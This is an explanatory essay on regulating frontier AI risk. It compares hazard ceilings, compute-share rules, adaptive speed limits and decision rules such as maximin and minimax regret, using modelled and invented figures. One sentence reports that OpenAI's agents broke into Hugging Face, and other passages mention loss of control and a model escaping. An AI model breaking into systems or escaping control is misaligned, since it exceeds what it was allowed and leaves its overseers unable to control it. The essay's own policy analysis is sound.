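Even a perfectly enforced ceiling on the hazard would not guarantee a low total chance of catastrophe. If the hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the total would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The 8 percent result comes from simulating a policy that keeps the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time. To guarantee a low total, a regulator would have to cap the total directly.

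### What stays fixed when the inputs change

The required productivity stays at 0.57 if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the hazard. But if the full-speed risk is 10 percent and the regulator keeps the ceiling at 0.0492, the final hazard is only about 4.4 times the ceiling, safety research needs at least 6.2 months, and the required productivity drops to 0.21. Whatever the values, anyone who supplies a final hazard, a ceiling and a deadline can use the same method to calculate how productive safety research has to be.

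Other changes affect how much service customers lose more than whether the policy is feasible. If full-speed development takes 36 months, the required productivity falls to 0.50 and Gan's policy works at 0.59 or above. But customers then receive nothing for 48 of the 60 months and lose 43 percent of five-year services under the policy. The policy also relies on early safety knowledge applying to later models. If half of that knowledge stops being useful by the end, the policy requires productivity above the fitted value.

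Gan's companion paper has a more robust result, a threshold for deciding whether computing power for safety research should come from customers or from work on more capable models. The threshold is the same whether the full-speed risk is 75 or 25 percent, because that risk multiplies the benefit of using either source by the same factor and so cancels out.

In the baseline, customers are the cheaper source if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of computing power once development is complete. This threshold stays between about 60 and 64 percent when Gan varies the length of development from nine to 36 months, and between 61.8 and 65.3 percent under different assumptions about how the danger builds up.

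The threshold depends much more on how quickly the value of extra AI services declines as customers get more of them. It falls to 43 percent if the value declines slowly and exceeds 100 percent if it declines quickly. In the second case, the computing power should come from capability research whatever happens afterwards. Short-run estimates of demand for language models suggest a quick decline, though customers may respond differently over longer periods.

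### Which designs do better

A ceiling holds the danger fixed and lets development take as long as necessary. Rules that set how developers divide their computing power instead fix the development dates, and the remaining risk depends on how well safety research works.

Gan compares four designs under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. He varies, for example, how productive it is, how well its results apply to stronger models and whether it also speeds up capabilities.

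| Rule | Smallest benefit, or largest harm | Largest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety | Risk falls 21 points | Risk falls 68 points |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Risk falls 15 points | Risk falls 71 points |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Risk rises 24 points | Risk falls 74 points |
| Delay in using new models for research | Risk rises 12 points | Risk falls 36 points |

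The first two rules reduce risk in every case because they move computing power into safety research early. The ceiling produces both the best and the worst result in the table. These comparisons favour the rules somewhat, because Gan adjusts each rule to suit each set of assumptions, whereas a real regulator would have to choose the settings in advance.

If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because slower development leaves dangerous models in use for longer. Delaying the use of new models for research raises it by 16.8 points, because this slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the developer resumes with more computing power and passes through the dangerous stages faster. This reduction depends on Gan's assumption that catching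 up quickly is not dangerous in itself.

A government could therefore prefer an early pause with extra safety research to delaying the use of new models, without agreeing on the total risk. It would still need some reason to think that safety research works, and the ranking does not show that either policy is better than having neither.

### A speed limit that adapts to evidence

The regulator may also know less than the company. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proves that an adaptive speed limit gives the best possible worst-case result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. Such a limit caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, and the cap changes as evidence arrives.

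In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody can reverse a decision to scale it up. People learn about it by using it and by waiting. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is at least as willing to gamble as society, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

The regulator caps the speed of scaling up the technology at the pace it would choose itself, using only its own information. A company with no extra information will go as fast as the cap allows, so society gets what the regulator planned. A company that goes slower must have learned something discouraging. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it slow down is also a good reason for society to want it to.

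The earlier example of slow adoption, in which launching an AI system to a tenth of users first was worth $3.9 trillion, illustrates this. Suppose a tenth is the smallest practical launch and the regulator caps the first year at that level. If the company has no private evidence about whether the system is harmful, society gets $3.9 trillion on average. If the company can tell in advance and cancels harmful launches, the average rises to about $4.1 trillion. A company that knows its system is safe will find the cap frustrating, and society loses some early benefits, but society still does no worse than under the regulator's own plan.

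Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with the same guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. The result matters when a government cannot bind its successors.

The guarantee covers what the company might know and want, but not the chance that the technology is harmful or the size of the harm, which the regulator has to supply. A regulator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent could set very different limits, and both limits would satisfy the theorem. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival could overtake a company that obeys the cap. The guarantee would fail if the company were more cautious than society, since it might stop when society would gain from continuing.

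Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Evidence like that should affect an adaptive limit, but the theorem does not quantify the effect.

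### Choosing without probabilities

Several decision rules try to do without probabilities altogether. Suppose a government has three policies, with these invented net benefits in trillions of dollars:

| Policy | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | −50 | 50 |
| Speed limit | 7 | −5 | 5 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under maximin, the best policy is the one with the best worst case, which is the pause. Under minimax regret, each policy is compared with the best one for the same circumstances, and the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall is preferred. That policy is the speed limit, which is worth $3 trillion less than full speed if AI is safe and $5 trillion less than a pause if AI is dangerous. Its maximum shortfall is therefore $5 trillion, the smallest of the three.

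Someone willing to use probabilities would choose full speed if they put the chance of danger below about 6 percent, the speed limit if they put it between 6 and 58 percent, and the pause if they put it higher. The speed limit is right for a wide range of beliefs, although not for those of the sceptical forecasters.

A strong precautionary principle forbids any policy that might cause serious harm unless somebody shows it is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Developing frontier AI at full speed might lead to a loss of control, but pausing might leave the world without a defence against a pandemic or let a less careful country take the lead. The principle seems to give clear advice only when people look at the dangers on one side.

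Maximin at least ranks the options, but only by their worst cases. It would require the pause even if the chance of danger were one in a billion and the pause gave up $10 trillion. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein rejects it as a general rule but finds it defensible when officials cannot assign probabilities and avoiding the worst case does not cost a great deal. Filters against biological weapons meet that second condition better than a long pause does. As with pandemics, maximin gives no answer if every policy has the same worst case, which could happen if other countries ignored a pause.

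Minimax regret counts missed gains as well as losses. Its weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result, so anyone who controls the list of options can influence the choice. Suppose an adviser adds an unrestricted race, worth $60 trillion if AI is safe and minus $500 trillion if it is dangerous. The race has by far the largest regret, so the rule rejects it. But including it raises the regret of the other policies in the safe case. The largest regret is now $60 trillion for the pause, $53 trillion for the speed limit and still $50 trillion for full speed, so the rule switches from the speed limit to full speed.

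The rule works better when the list covers a well-defined set. Gan applies it to fixed divisions of computing power under 13 sets of assumptions about safety research. In the ten where safety work does not also speed up capabilities, the chance of catastrophe under the rule's choice is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the choice a fully informed regulator would make from the same list. In the three where it does, the gap reaches 5.9 points in one of his main cases. Learning whether safety work speeds up capabilities would remove that gap, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

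The productivity of safety research has a large effect on how much risk remains but a small one on which division of computing power is best. This does not conflict with Gan's other paper, which addresses a different question and finds that productivity determines whether a regulator can keep its promises. A division with low regret can still leave a high risk. In Gan's baseline, the best constant division leaves a 58 percent chance of catastrophe.

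### Testing many futures and keeping options open

Robust decision making starts with a policy instead of a forecast. Analysts test the policy in hundreds of plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts this with "predict-then-act" planning, which can end in deadlock when people disagree about the forecast or in overconfidence when they agree.

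The method is useful for finding weaknesses, but it does not remove the need to judge how likely each future is. A policy's success in 900 of 1,000 futures means little unless the analyst has a reason for including those futures in those proportions. Counting them equally treats them as equally likely. An analyst who adds 1,000 futures in which AI is harmless can make almost any restriction look wasteful.

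Mengesha proposes a registry that would avoid some of this disagreement. Companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what evidence would make them act and what they would do. People who disagree about how likely a model is to escape can still agree on who should shut down which servers if one does. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing when they did not know where the dangerous threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Published plans could help by showing each party what the others will do.

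The plans still need triggers. A trigger that is too sensitive produces false alarms, which damage its credibility and create pressure to relax it, while one that is not sensitive enough lets harm build up before anyone responds.

A government can also pay to keep its options open. *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently later. Similarly, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance.

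Suppose such preparations cost $1 billion and make the speed limit in the table possible, where otherwise the only choice would be full speed. If AI is dangerous, the speed limit is worth $45 trillion more than full speed. The preparations pay for themselves if there is at least a one in 45,000 chance that AI is dangerous and the government will need them and use them well. This argument is much easier to defend than one for an immediate pause because the cost is capped, even though the benefits are invented.

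But preparing to regulate also carries wider risks. A later government could use its new powers badly, for instance by delaying safe models for years. As with the incident-reporting rule, legislators can limit the potential harm, in this case by funding inspectors and tests now and requiring a separate vote before anyone can order a slowdown.

A government can also lose options by waiting. It cannot recall published model weights, and it may have little time left once the danger is obvious. In Gan's full-speed scenario, which lasts 18 months, the hazard passes the ceiling after about 13 months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A pause that starts in the final month adds more risk than it removes, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains for new safety research to make safer.
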